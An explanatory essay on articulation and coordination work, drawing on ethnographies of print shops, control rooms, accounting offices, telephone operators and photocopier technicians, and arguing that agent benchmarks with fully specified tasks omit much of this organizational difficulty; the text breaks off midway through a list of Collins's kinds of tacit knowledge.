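# What agent benchmarks miss about the invisible coordination work in real jobs

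## What is coordination work, and what does an agent benchmark measure?

Coordination work is the part of a job spent fitting one's own work to other people's. It includes finding out who knows what, getting approval, rescheduling when something is late, and noticing problems in time to fix them. Sociologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly under the name articulation work. An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser, a code editor or email to pursue a goal over many steps. Researchers compare agents using agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment to act in and a rule for scoring the result. One person could do most of these tasks alone once somebody had set them up. How much an employer or a forecaster can learn from the scores therefore depends on how much of a real job consists of that setting up.

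The question has become practical because agents now finish long software tasks and companies offer them as something close to staff. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) cite Claude Tag, from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of an AI colleague, and Meta's Muse as a personal agent that acts on its user's behalf. They also observe that the economic effects of AI have so far been smaller and more uneven than the pace of model development would suggest. They suggest that difficulty with coordination may be one of several reasons, but do not try to show that it is the main one.

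### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which tasks a technology can take over or make more productive. This approach is practical partly because catalogues of tasks already exist. O\*NET, the standard American classification of occupations, describes what people in each occupation do, and researchers have used its entries to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI.

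Such catalogues do include entries about coordinating the work of others. But as Barres and colleagues point out, each entry describes a task in isolation from the organization in which someone performs it. Their example is a production engineer who, to carry out a plan, needs information from the design department, the finance department's approval to buy parts, and a manager's final decision. The plan is the focal task, meaning the work that yields the named product. A catalogue can list both the plan and "obtain approvals" without recording that the plan depends on finance's approval, or that finance will want the design department's figures before giving it.

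### Where the idea of articulation work comes from

The term goes back to Anselm Strauss, an American sociologist who spent years studying work in hospitals. His collection *Creating Sociological Awareness*, which includes the 1985 article that later writers drew on, starts from the project, such as inventing a computer, building a house or treating one patient. Every project has an "arc of work", which is all the tasks it requires, some in sequence and some at the same time. When a heart patient arrives in the surgical recovery room, for instance, the staff have to make perhaps ten or twenty connections between the patient's body and machines. Two or three nurses or technicians make the connections they are skilled at, a physician makes others, and perhaps four more people wait at the foot of the bed for their turn.

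Each connection is a task for one person, but someone also has to link the tasks to one another and to the people who will do them. Strauss called this articulation work and treated it as another type of work, in addition to medical and technical work. A plan can cover only some of it. Except in very standard projects, unexpected events change the tasks and their order, and the participants know the full arc of the work only when they look back on it.

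Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star brought the term "articulation work" into research on office computer systems in 1986, where its emphasis shifted to dealing with the unexpected. In *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a section of their book *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star cite that research when they describe articulation work as whatever "gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected". For example, the host of a talk forgets to order a projector, so the speaker quickly prints a handout. Everybody does some of this work, and head nurses, secretaries, parents and air traffic controllers do a great deal of it. It is a problem for people who design computer systems because such improvisation always changes how people use a technology, so a model of only the official procedure won't quite match what anyone does.

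*The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) then distinguished articulation work from the articulation process, which the earlier article had treated as one. Articulation work is putting together specific tasks, sequences of tasks and subprojects. The articulation process is the larger effort, at every level of an organization, to bring all the elements of the work together and keep them together. It includes securing money and equipment, dividing the labor, matching people's motives to their tasks, and supervising. People keep it going by persuading, teaching and negotiating with each other, and at times by manipulation or coercion. Strauss also makes a point that applies directly to tests of a single agent: even a task that one worker does alone usually involves dealing with others before and after, to fit it to the tasks it depends on and the tasks that depend on it.

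In 1992, Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon made coordination work central to computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a new field that studies how people work together and how computers might help them. *Taking CSCW Seriously* (2020), a newsletter commentary that borrows the title of their article, quotes their claim that people who cooperate must do things "extraneous to the activities that contribute directly to fashioning the product or service". They have to divide, allocate, schedule and mesh their separate activities, which someone working alone would not have to do.

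The other claim is that the devices people adopt to reduce this burden, such as forms, schedules and shared files, need articulation work of their own. Teams hold meetings about meetings. Some keep a wall of sticky notes to work out what they will later enter into the project-management software. The newsletter concludes that nobody can design articulation work away and that a tool can only support it. The argument for why some coordination always remains is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much remains, and it would still hold if a tool removed nine-tenths of the burden.

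Combined, these accounts define articulation work as fitting together tasks, people, resources and timing, and getting them back on track. It overlaps with repair and tacit knowledge. Repair means restoring a machine, a process or a shared understanding after it breaks down. Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot fully put into words.

### Why this work is hard to see

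Some people, such as project managers, are formally assigned to coordinate, and Strauss calls this explicit articulation work. Secretaries on research projects do much articulation work implicitly, and their colleagues regard them as invaluable but seldom credit them.

Coordination is also hard to see in routine work. Strauss describes the replacement of a smashed hipbone, an operation that surgical teams have performed thousands of times. It involves many specialists and many steps, yet when it goes to plan, neither the staff nor the patient complains about a lack of coordination. That coordination rests on years of earlier negotiation, persuasion and searching for resources, whose results are now built into the equipment, training and standard procedures. The people involved may experience it as automatic and be unable to say how it happens. They notice it only when something goes wrong,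 usually for as long as the trouble lasts.

Whether coordination is visible depends on the setting. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these indicators vary with the setting. Work is therefore invisible when the measures, job descriptions or managers in a particular setting do not register it. Someone at the next desk can easily see the secretary's rescheduling, but a report that counts publications omits it.

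A benchmark score is an indicator in this sense. If the scoring rule checks a finished file, the score measures the file and any coordination visible in it. The rest is omitted by design, and benchmark designers could choose other indicators to capture more of it.

### The service date

Barres and colleagues give an example in a paper that audits AI benchmarks. Two companies have merged, and a human resources (HR) employee has to determine the service date for a group of staff. This is the day from which an employer counts a person's length of service, and it may affect holiday or pension rights. The correct date could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some information may be confidential. The order in which the HR employee approaches people also matters because the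 deadline is close.

Suppose an employee joined the acquired company on March 3, 2014, later took six months of unpaid leave, and transferred to the new employer on July 1, 2026. The service date takes seconds to calculate under either of two rules. It is September 3, 2014 if the new employer recognizes earlier service but excludes unpaid leave, and July 1, 2026 if it recognizes no earlier service.

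The HR employee needs most of a week to choose between two rules for counting service. The handbook counts from the first day with the present employer, while the merger agreement includes earlier service. The agreement is confidential, so the HR employee needs a lawyer's permission to read the clause, which doesn't mention unpaid leave. The consultant who helped draft it remembers what the two sides intended, but takes two days to answer email. Only a former payroll clerk knows that the old company sometimes recorded unpaid leave as sick leave. Payroll closes on Friday. If the HR employee writes to the consultant before reading the clause, they will ask the wrong question and lose two of the five days. They also may not have the authority to rule that the agreement overrides the handbook, in which case they will have to find someone else and persuade that person to decide.

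Here the focal task is working out the date. The articulation work is getting permission, putting the enquiries in the right order and finding someone who can decide. The clerk has tacit knowledge of the simplest kind, a fact that nobody wrote down. If a wrong date reaches payroll, the HR employee has to do repair work, which means tracing the error, correcting it and placating the person affected.

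Barres and colleagues use the case to separate two sources of difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard the task itself is once the worker has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty is the added difficulty of locating those things, reconciling them or obtaining them from other people and activities. The two can vary independently. Calculating current inventory from a firm's own records is easy in both ways, while a complex engineering problem with a complete specification is hard only technically. The service date is hard only organizationally, and designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard in both ways.

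The number of people involved is a poor guide to organizational difficulty. Twenty people who work largely independently may need little coordination, while the HR employee has trouble with five sources because what to ask one depends on what another has said. There is also more than one kind of organizational difficulty. Someone may be very good at finding and checking information but unable to balance the competing interests of two departments.

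The distinction is conceptual. Barres and colleagues label their chart of it illustrative and do not place tasks on it by measurement. Two of the four researchers also work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and evaluations and could gain from demand for new kinds of test. A more basic problem is that the boundary depends on how the task is described. If the handbook, the clause and a note of the clerk's recollection were all in one folder, much of the organizational difficulty would become a reading exercise, whereas the HR employee also had to discover that there was a clerk to ask.

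### What goes into a benchmark

That folder is roughly what a benchmark designer would prepare. The designer writes an instruction that states the goal, in this case to determine the person's service date from the attached documents. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, here the folder and a spreadsheet program, usually in a copy that the designer can reset between attempts. Tools let the agent act, for example by opening files and running calculations. A scoring rule checks the outcome against a criterion of success, which here might be the date September 3, 2014. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which records how well or how quickly skilled people do the same tasks.

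A long-horizon evaluation uses tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tests models on tasks of many lengths and summarizes the results as a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour time horizon would be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

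Benchmarks have moved much closer to real work. Early ones tested a single skill, such as classifying images. Broader tests of knowledge and reasoning followed, then tests in which agents fix faults in code or navigate websites, and recently tasks drawn from professional practice. According to Barres and colleagues, designers have made benchmarks harder in much the same way throughout, by changing the focal task so that it requires more specialist knowledge, more steps or longer documents. The setting stays at what they call its null value. The agent receives the objective and has the authority to act, the information is in the prompt or within reach, and often only the agent's own actions change the environment. Designers rarely state these assumptions because they are part of the format.

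In the service-date folder, the designer did the articulation work beforehand by finding the sources and deciding which of them counted and what the question was.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can apply a contract clause should hold everything else constant, and Barres and colleagues grant that this can be essential for identifying technical capability. But the resulting score can mislead readers who take it as evidence about a whole job. METR uses the term "messiness" for features of real tasks that test tasks tend to lack, such as changing conditions or unclear criteria for success. Messiness overlaps with organizational difficulty but is not the same thing, since a person working alone can face a messy problem. Benchmarks also affect research, because laboratories work to improve whatever they can measure, so a skill that no benchmark scores may get less attention in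 training.

Putting other people back into the test makes it hard to compare agents fairly. If a colleague in the environment can change its state, two agents may face different problems, and a difference in their scores may have little to do with the agents. A common solution is to have a language model play the coworker, customer or manager. The lawyer, the consultant and the payroll clerk could all be models with a script and a few facts to disclose. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether people simulated this way are valid stand-ins for real ones.

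## What did ethnographers find people doing to keep work flowing?

Designing an agent benchmark that includes colleagues requires knowing what colleagues do for each other on an ordinary day. Much of the evidence comes from ethnographers, who watch and often record people at work and ask them about it. This approach suits work that job descriptions omit, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to count.

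Bonnie Nardi and Yrjö Engeström edited a special journal issue on invisible work. Its introduction, *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi 1998), distinguishes four kinds. The first is work done out of sight, such as a reference librarian's searches. The second is work done in plain view that passes for routine but takes knowledge and problem-solving, such as that of telephone operators. The third is work done by overlooked people, such as domestic workers. The fourth is informal activity that appears in nobody's job description, such as open-ended meetings, gossip and storytelling. Articulation work can fall under any of these.

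### How a print shop kept its machines busy

Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, studied three sites of a British printing company with more than 2,000 staff. The company had won a contract to do the printing for a government organization. Each site had to combine small same-day jobs, which customers handed over a counter, with larger ones due in ten days. Staff had little notice of orders and almost no control over when they arrived. Staff aimed for what the researchers call a smooth flow, in which nobody is overloaded while others sit idle, no job needlessly holds up the rest, and each machine is used for the work it does best.

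Operators kept work flowing partly by taking jobs out of order. Each job traveled with a docket (a copy of the customer's order) and waited in a tray beside the next machine it needed. The trays were sorted by delivery date, but operators read the dockets to judge how long each job would take and whether slow processes lay ahead of it. Order mattered most on the digital machines, which could copy one job while scanning another. An operator would look for a long, dull job, such as several thousand copies on white paper, and start it. The job then needed only paper and an occasional check, so the operator had time to scan, crop and clean up the next few. Long jobs were also useful around lunch, because one operator could start the run and a colleague returning from a break could finish it.

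Staff also started work before the order arrived. For a monthly report, they could print the covers and the standard introduction before they had the month's text. Some customers telephoned, and staff filled in the order form afterwards. Predictable work gave staff a rough schedule into which they could fit everything else.

A third method was watching and listening. The layout let operators see each other, and they could also hear the machines. A beep meant a paper jam or an empty tray, and an experienced operator could tell from a change in pitch that the paper was about to run out. If the person who had started the job was elsewhere, someone else refilled the tray.

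Office staff gave the people on the customer counter work that they could drop when a customer came in, and avoided giving them anything urgent or anything that required special materials. At one northern site, a large window separated the shop floor from the counter, where Mary worked. An operator with too much to do could catch Mary's eye, get a nod and pass a job across.

These methods are hard to separate from the printing itself. In Bowers and colleagues' account, a competent operator who picks up a job also decides whether it is theirs, whether to do it next and who should have it afterwards, and so helps to organize the whole shop floor. Technical and organizational difficulty are also hard to separate, since choosing the right job for the digital machine involves both.

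### Coordination by overhearing

Listening played a larger part in the control rooms of the London Underground. Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, examined the tacit practices staff there used to keep each other informed. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* summarizes their conference paper from a year earlier on the Bakerloo Line control room, where they made audio and video recordings, observed the staff and interviewed them. The line controller manages the gaps between trains and tries to keep to a paper timetable. An information assistant at the same desk deals with stations and makes announcements.

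The controller and the assistant have formally separate jobs, and each is usually busy with their own. But the assistant overhears the controller's telephone calls, infers what has gone wrong on the line and acts on it. A controller who is rewriting part of the timetable mutters the numbers aloud, which lets the assistant follow the change without being told. They also catch each other's oversights. In one episode, the controller was on the telephone and had not noticed a crisis. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor to attract the controller's attention without openly correcting someone in another role.

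To understand such a cue, a colleague must know what has already happened that day, and the shared displays do not show all of that. Heath and Luff concluded that giving each person their own display would make the work harder, because nobody could then see where a colleague was looking. This is difficult for a benchmark to capture because much of the information reaches people who never asked for it. If simulated colleagues respond only to direct messages, the agent has nothing to overhear. However, a control room is an extreme case, because a small team shares a desk during emergencies. Many office workers now coordinate in writing, which an agent could read.

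### One job, one operator, one process

When the company took on the Department's printing, it had to accommodate an idea of the work that differed from the print shop's own. The contract required the company to record shop-floor activity on a computer system as it happened, and the Department could inspect the resulting reports at monthly audit meetings. The company chose PRINTFLOW PF2, a workflow system (software that orders or records work as it moves from step to step). Operators used keypads around the shop floor to enter their name and the job number when they started a process, and the materials used and wasted when they finished.

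The system could not record a job without a number. If staff started a job before it had one, they could enter the details later, but this made the stock figures and the live view of the shop floor wrong. If they entered nothing, the company would charge for work that its records didn't show.

The system also treated every job as a series of processes, each ending before the next began, and allowed each operator only one process at a time. Someone who had logged a long copying run could not log the scanning they did alongside it, although scanning took the most labor and the company wanted to bill for it separately. If three people shared a big job, one feeding paper, one unloading copies and one scanning the next pages, they had to agree on which of them had officially done it, and the other two would appear idle. An operator who took over a machine at lunchtime had to log the work under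 the absent colleague's name, so the record did not show the colleague's lunch break.

Entering jobs on the keypads also took time. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes, and an operator might handle dozens of jobs in a day. Two copies took about as long to record as 20,000, so recording added proportionally more work to small jobs, including those for customers waiting at the counter.

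The London site tried to use the system as intended and relied on two built-in workarounds. One let operators group small jobs and enter a single total, which the system divided equally. If a group contained a two-copy job and a 200-copy job, each would be recorded as 101 copies, so staff could safely group only jobs that were nearly alike. The other let operators enter a second process after finishing it, provided they had kept their own note of the time. The site had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months, staff had cleared their trays during the working day only once, after the system had been down for three days.

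The northern sites gave up on live recording. Office staff registered jobs in the morning, operators wrote what they did on the paper dockets, and nobody used the keypads. At the end of the day or the next morning, one office worker typed everything in. This gave the Department its account of the work, but the company lost live monitoring, which had been one of the system's attractions.

The system tracked individual jobs and workers by the clock, whereas the operators handled many jobs at once. The company kept it because the contract required it and because the company could use the reports to justify its charges. Bowers and colleagues do not claim that the system's model of printing was simply wrong, and they concede that such a system might be "a reasonable solution" if, among other things, the bidder includes the extra work in its price and the client doesn't demand records that make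 the service worse.

The study shows clearly how the recording rules clashed with the operators' methods, but its evidence that the system slowed work down is weaker. The overtime began with the contract, when the company also took on the Department's work, and there is no earlier period for comparison. The three-day breakdown suggests the system was slowing people down, but it happened once, and Bowers and colleagues give no figures for output or hours.

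### Orderly records from disorderly cases

Like workers at the northern sites, staff in the accounting office that Suchman studied in 1979 commonly completed the record after the work (*Office Procedure as Practical Action*, 1983). The official procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps. The purchasing office issued an order, the receiving department ticked off the goods as they arrived, and the accounting office matched both records with the supplier's invoice, checked the figures, paid, and filed everything together.

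Suchman recorded a clerk and a supervisor dealing with a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original purchase order was missing. According to the receiving record, all eight items had arrived, but the paid file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8. Six items seemed unpaid, yet the supplier said that payment for items 6 and 7 would complete the transaction.

While the supervisor went through past payments, the clerk reread the papers and noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. It showed $117 in tax, which was too much for the goods listed on it, three units for $156. The missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company must already have paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the first page in return.

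Suchman concluded that the orderly procedure resulted from the staff's work. They knew what a finished record should contain and worked out how to produce it case by case. She did not consider this faking, because accounting staff show that they have followed the procedure by putting the record in order. Once page one arrived, the file would look as if the seven steps had run smoothly. Anyone who builds test tasks from such files, or from the print shop's end-of-day entries, is using records that omit most of the coordination.

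She also set out two ways to design an office system. The designer can treat a procedure as a list of steps, so people have to do the interpreting before they enter anything, or build a tool that helps with the inquiry itself. The folder prepared for the service-date task follows the step-by-step design. An agent with scans of the whole paid file could probably find the missing page, which takes careful reading and some arithmetic. But someone would still need to have scanned the pile of problem cases on the office shelf, and a supervisor would have to be willing to pay on an incomplete record.

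This is a single episode, and Suchman meant her analysis to be "suggestive rather than exhaustive". It is stronger evidence than most single episodes because accounting has unusually explicit standards, so improvisation is more surprising there than in, say, an advertising agency. Fikes and Henderson (1980), two AI researchers at the same Xerox laboratory, had also argued that carrying out an office procedure is fundamentally different from executing a program, because people often have to plan and solve problems to find out what to do. But Suchman thanks both of them for their help, so their argument does not independently confirm hers.

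### The standard telephone call

Only one of these cases includes counts of how often the overlooked work occurred. Directory assistance operators at the American telephone company U S WEST looked up numbers for callers. Calls averaged less than half a minute, and there were so many that saving a tenth of a second on each was worth a lot of money. Nardi recounts that people at the company thought in terms of a "canonical call", a standard call meant to represent all the others. This hid how much real calls varied and led to a poor design for a partly automated service.

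In *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) first worked with the company's training staff to describe what operators do. They then videotaped ten operators for an hour each, asked them to comment on their own tapes, and analyzed 50 calls from each. In 53% of the calls, the operator did at least one kind of what the researchers call knowledge work, such as helping callers work out what they needed. For example, a caller with a traffic ticket might not know which court to ask for, so the operator would find out by asking whether it was a moving violation. At a second office 700 miles away, the researchers scored 410 calls handled by eight operators live, without video, and found such work in 41%.

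Earlier researchers had concluded that toll operators, who help callers place and pay for calls, did little or no problem-solving. Their models divided each call into routine steps and predicted its length very well. Muller and colleagues watched one toll operator handle 128 calls and found knowledge work in 38% of them. Calls that only needed connecting and billing made up 46% of the total, and 17% of these involved knowledge work, so more than half of the remaining calls must have involved it too. Muller and colleagues argue that the models were accurate about the routine calls, and that the modelers had probably looked at little else.

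Muller (1999), in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, later asked how other analysts could have missed work that seemed obvious to his team. Much like Star and Strauss, he attributed the invisibility to the analysts' perspective. According to Nardi, he added that researchers who use formal modeling get no warning when they have omitted something. His team redesigned the partly automated service, changing the pace of the conversation and how much of it the machine handled. The new version did better than the first prototype on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per call.

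An agent benchmark can go wrong in the same way. Like the standard call, a standard task arrives with a clear request and the necessary details. A high score on such tasks is a real result, as high accuracy on the routine calls was, but a designer can measure that performance very precisely without learning what share of the work the tasks represent.

The parallel fails in some respects. The operators' extra work was mostly understanding a stranger's vague request within a 30-second conversation, which language models do well. They seldom had to wait for approval or reconcile two departments. The standard call was also the easy part of the job, whereas benchmark designers often pick tasks that are technically harder than most of a working day. Muller's team could sample from all the calls because every call passed through the same switchboard, but nobody has a comparable list of everything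 that happens in, for example, an HR department.

The figures also call for some caution. The operators' union chose the ten participants, and the union and the company were already writing descriptions of other jobs as knowledge work, so both had some interest in the result. The researchers devised the categories and did the scoring. Nardi gives no numbers for the redesign, and a second prototype often improves on the first whether or not anyone has studied the work. The general finding has some support elsewhere. In *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, Whalen, Whalen and Henderson found that call-center sales staff also improvised, coordinating each conversation with the tools on their desks.

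### What AI researchers left out of their own work

People can overlook coordination even when describing their own jobs. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among AI researchers who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge, usually as a set of rules. They described their work to her as programming and system design. According to Nardi's summary of her finding, they consistently left out meetings and other dealings with people, which they did not regard as real work, although the work would not have been done without them. Forsythe called such omissions "deletions", a term she took from Susan Leigh Star.

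In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe connected this habit with a known weakness of expert systems. They could do well within a narrow area but fail abruptly just outside it, which their builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". The builders saw this as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their own assumptions contributed to it, because they collected experts' knowledge in a similarly selective way.

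Her fieldwork supports the observation about how AI researchers described their jobs better than this explanation. Hand-written rules would probably have been brittle no matter who collected them, and current models get most of their knowledge from text rather than interviews. But people still write benchmark tasks, often by asking professionals what they do, and those professionals may leave out the same things Forsythe's researchers did. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* is a later ethnography of computer-vision laboratories that covers the building of benchmark datasets.

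### How much can fieldwork establish?

Fieldwork is a good way to find kinds of work that nobody had thought to count. Suchman taped the accountants because people make events sound more orderly than they were when they recall them in an interview. A questionnaire about coordination would probably have missed the nod through Mary's window, and Muller's team had to watch operators closely to learn what knowledge work looked like before they could count it.

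The studies show much less about how much of this work people do. Nobody timed how long operators in the print shop spent juggling trays, so it might have taken 2% of their day or 20%. Muller's figures are shares of calls, and a call counts the same whether the problem-solving took two seconds or 20. There is also little evidence of what happens when the work stops. Nardi describes how Apple closed its highly regarded company library after an executive remarked that the engineers should already know what was in it, but she does not report what the engineers lost.

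The choice of sites is another problem. Researchers tend to go where they expect intricate teamwork or trouble with technology, so they are less likely to study workplaces where new software worked well. Nardi does mention a case like this, in which Swedish home-care managers welcomed a computer system because it made forms and statistics easier, even though it ignored the informal network they relied on. The best-known studies are also not independent of each other. Suchman worked for Xerox, Button worked for its British affiliate Rank Xerox, and Rank Xerox helped fund Heath and Luff. Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, the classic account of repair, came from the same research community. The findings may still be right, but four connected studies are weaker evidence of a general pattern than four unconnected ones would be.

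By the mid-1990s, researchers in the field were arguing over what the studies were for. Plowman, Rogers and Ramage (1995), in *What Are Workplace Studies For?*, surveyed 75 papers and found few that gave specific design guidelines. They suspected that sociologists' accounts of working life were too far from the kind of information software developers could use. Bob Anderson, a sociologist, agreed that guidelines were scarce but thought the form in which ethnographers presented their findings was a distraction. He had argued in 1994 that people who saw ethnography as a way to specify software misunderstood it, and that designers could do their own fieldwork without ethnography.

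Schmidt (1998), in *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW*, thought both sides had treated two questions as one. He doubted that studying a workplace often tells a designer what to build for it, but he thought such studies essential for correcting the ideas designers bring with them. Competent people deliberately spare their colleagues the details of how they cope, so cooperation looks effortless even to those taking part. Everyday experience is therefore a poor guide to how it works. He credited the control-room study, along with research on air traffic control, with persuading computer scientists to build software that lets people see what their colleagues are doing.

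That influence is hard to check because, by Schmidt's own account, it mostly passed through conversations within research teams. Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath also accept in *Workplace Studies* that no method turns a workplace study into design guidelines. The same would apply to benchmark designers, who can learn from the print shop what to look for but not how many points to give it.

Schmidt's argument applies directly to the stated goal in benchmarks. He cites Louis Bucciarelli's research on engineering projects, in which each participant saw the product differently and much of the work was getting them to agree on what mattered. In Schmidt's reading, by the time they had a shared goal, they had for practical purposes finished the design. A benchmark designer who states the goal in the first line of the instructions has already done that part of the engineers' job.

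## How do people handle breakdowns, and what unwritten knowledge do they use?

Much of the skill in the print shop and the control room lay in preventing trouble. Photocopier technicians seldom had that chance, because customers usually called them after a machine had failed. In the 1980s, Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, took the company's technician training and then followed technicians on their calls. His book *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes what they did when the manual didn't help.

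According to Orr and Crowfoot's *Design by Anecdote* (1992), Xerox's official position was that technicians only needed to be able to read and to use hand tools, because the service manual would direct everything else. Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, traces this view to the years after the Vietnam War. The supply of military-trained technicians had dried up, so Xerox planned to hire less skilled people and replaced explanations of how the machines worked with decision trees. Technicians followed a tree from one test to the next, depending on the result, without being told what the tests were for.

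The trees could not cover faults that appeared only after the engineers had written the trees. For example, Xerox designed its 1075 copier for fewer than 40,000 copies a month but placed it in offices that made six or seven times as many, and unexpected problems soon followed. Technicians coped by working out what each test was checking and by using the manual's wiring and mechanical diagrams, which they trusted.

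### A four-hour diagnosis

Brand reproduces a story about the Xerox 1075 copier that Orr heard a senior technician tell colleagues. The copier used four parts called dicorotrons to manage the electrical fields that did the copying. On older machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced an improved board that survived the short, but the short then tripped a safety switch in the power supply and the whole machine crashed.

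The technician and a colleague named Weber were working on a copier that ran for about two cycles, shut down, and displayed error code E053 when it restarted. The code indicated a tripped circuit breaker, which could have many causes. They kept investigating and running the copier until, after one crash, it displayed a second code, F066, along with E053. F066 appeared only some of the time, so it was easy to dismiss as spurious. But its entry in the manual led them to the dicorotrons, which were not among the parts the manual listed to replace for E053. They found a dead dicorotron and replaced it, and the copier ran normally. The job took four hours.

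The manual contained the answer, but only under a code the machine seldom displayed. Other technicians learned a shortcut from the story. If a machine with the new board showed E053, they could keep running it until F066 appeared, or just check the dicorotrons first. Without the story, they might have replaced one part after another until the fault disappeared, which they called "shotgunning". They disliked this because they learned nothing about the cause, but they preferred it to leaving a customer with a broken machine.

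### Why technicians told stories

During a hard diagnosis, technicians often had plenty of facts that did not fit together. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) quotes Orr's explanation that recalling similar cases helped them try other interpretations of those facts. Information about the machine was often unreliable, but a story about an earlier case came from a particular person whose competence the listeners could judge. In most of the hard cases Orr observed, technicians found the solution by reinterpreting what they already knew and then testing the new interpretation, which was easier with a colleague present.

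After a repair, technicians told the story to inform people who had not been there. They normally worked alone, but a team shared responsibility for its calls, so everyone benefited if more people could solve a new problem. Telling the story was also the only way to get credit for solving the problem. Orr and Crowfoot point out that a story includes the circumstances in which its facts were true, which helps listeners judge whether it applies to the machine in front of them. Tellers were brief, but backed up and added detail if someone looked confused.

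Much of this happened over meals and card games. Many people at headquarters took Orr's study as proof that technicians were wasting paid time, and some managers suggested cutting back on the socializing to save money.

### The customer's part in the fault

About half of the problems came from how people used the copiers. They loaded paper with the curl facing the wrong way, bought cheap toner, or reused sheets that were oily enough from an earlier pass to make the rollers slip. The technicians had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer," because replacing a part would not have solved any of these problems for long.

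Technicians also relied on customers for evidence. They taught customers to notice where the paper had stopped and when in the cycle the trouble began, and gave them the words to describe it. The customer's report could still be wrong. On one call, the technician first looked through the spoiled copies in the trash and concluded that the machine had a different problem from the one the customer had reported. Orr found that technicians worried more about the social damage a colleague might do among their customers than about what might happen to the machine.

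A test task that opens with a correct description of the fault omits this part of the job, and so did the company's records. The dispatch office recorded the calls technicians took and closed, the time they needed and the parts they used, and these figures counted toward their performance reviews. Technicians also had reasons to hide the rest. One told a researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual, because they might suggest his service was nonstandard. He kept his tips for difficult faults on a separate sheet.

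### Repairing machines, processes and conversations

The technicians repaired equipment, while the accounting clerk with the missing invoice page repaired a process. The clerk had to get a stalled payment moving and leave a file that others could rely on. People also repair their shared understanding of what they are talking about, often so quickly that they barely notice.

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) analyzes a large collection of recorded conversations to see how people handle breakdowns. It uses "repair" for any effort to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. It prefers this term to "correction" because often nobody has made a mistake, as when a speaker pauses to search for a name.

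They also distinguish between starting a repair and completing it. Speakers most often notice and fix their own trouble before finishing their turn. A listener can start a repair by saying "Huh?" or "Who?", by repeating part of what the speaker said, or by offering an interpretation that begins "You mean". These repairs usually take several turns.

In one recording, a speaker named Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. The other person replies "most of them" and starts pointing some out. Annie then explains that the question was about the roads, not the shelters. Annie could spot the misunderstanding because the immediate answer revealed it. Someone who sends an agent a written instruction and gets a finished report hours later has far fewer chances to notice, unless the agent explains its interpretation along the way. However, the recordings are of spoken conversation, so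 they don't show how well people repair misunderstandings by email or chat.

One service call could involve all of this. Technicians who taught a customer the right word for a fault prevented a misunderstanding that would have made the next mechanical repair harder. Benchmark designers can fairly easily build a broken tool into a test. A stalled process is harder to include because it requires other people or systems whose work has to fit together, and testing for misunderstandings requires a participant who can misunderstand.

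### Breakdown as the normal condition

*Rethinking Repair* (Jackson, 2014) argues that researchers who study technology should start from decay and breakdown instead of invention and progress. Jackson describes the world as "always breaking" and argues that systems appear stable only because people keep repairing them. He treats repair as a form of articulation work.

Jackson also argues that repair is a source of innovation. One example is the early internet, which, according to the historian Janet Abbate, grew as people ran into the limits of existing protocols and worked around them. The new circuit board in the 1075 also fits this argument. It was an improvement but introduced a fault, so Xerox got the full benefit only after technicians worked out how to deal with it.

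Jackson's chapter is a deliberate provocation and does not measure how often things break. Everything wears out eventually, but a copier that fails every day makes for a very different job from one that fails once a year. The argument is more useful as a guide to designing test environments. Many workplaces depend on systems that people have been patching for years, while an agent usually starts a test in a clean copy. Where agents are in use, people also have to repair the agents' mistakes.

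### Knowledge that people cannot tell, or have not told

Michael Polanyi gave the standard formulation of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Such knowledge differs from knowledge that people simply haven't written down, such as the dicorotron fix, which the technician could have recorded in two sentences.

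The sociologist Harry Collins found both problems in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built at a Canadian defense laboratory. None succeeded using only published articles. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, but this contact did not guarantee success.

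Collins later explained that one requirement, unknown to the early builders, was a short wire between a capacitor and an electrode. Scientists who copied the layout of a working laser might keep the wire short by accident, but those who followed the circuit diagram might not, because the diagram does not show wire length.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

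- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not. They may want to keep it secret, not realize that someone else needs it, or, as with the wire, not know that it matters.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the human body, like keeping one's balance on a bicycle.
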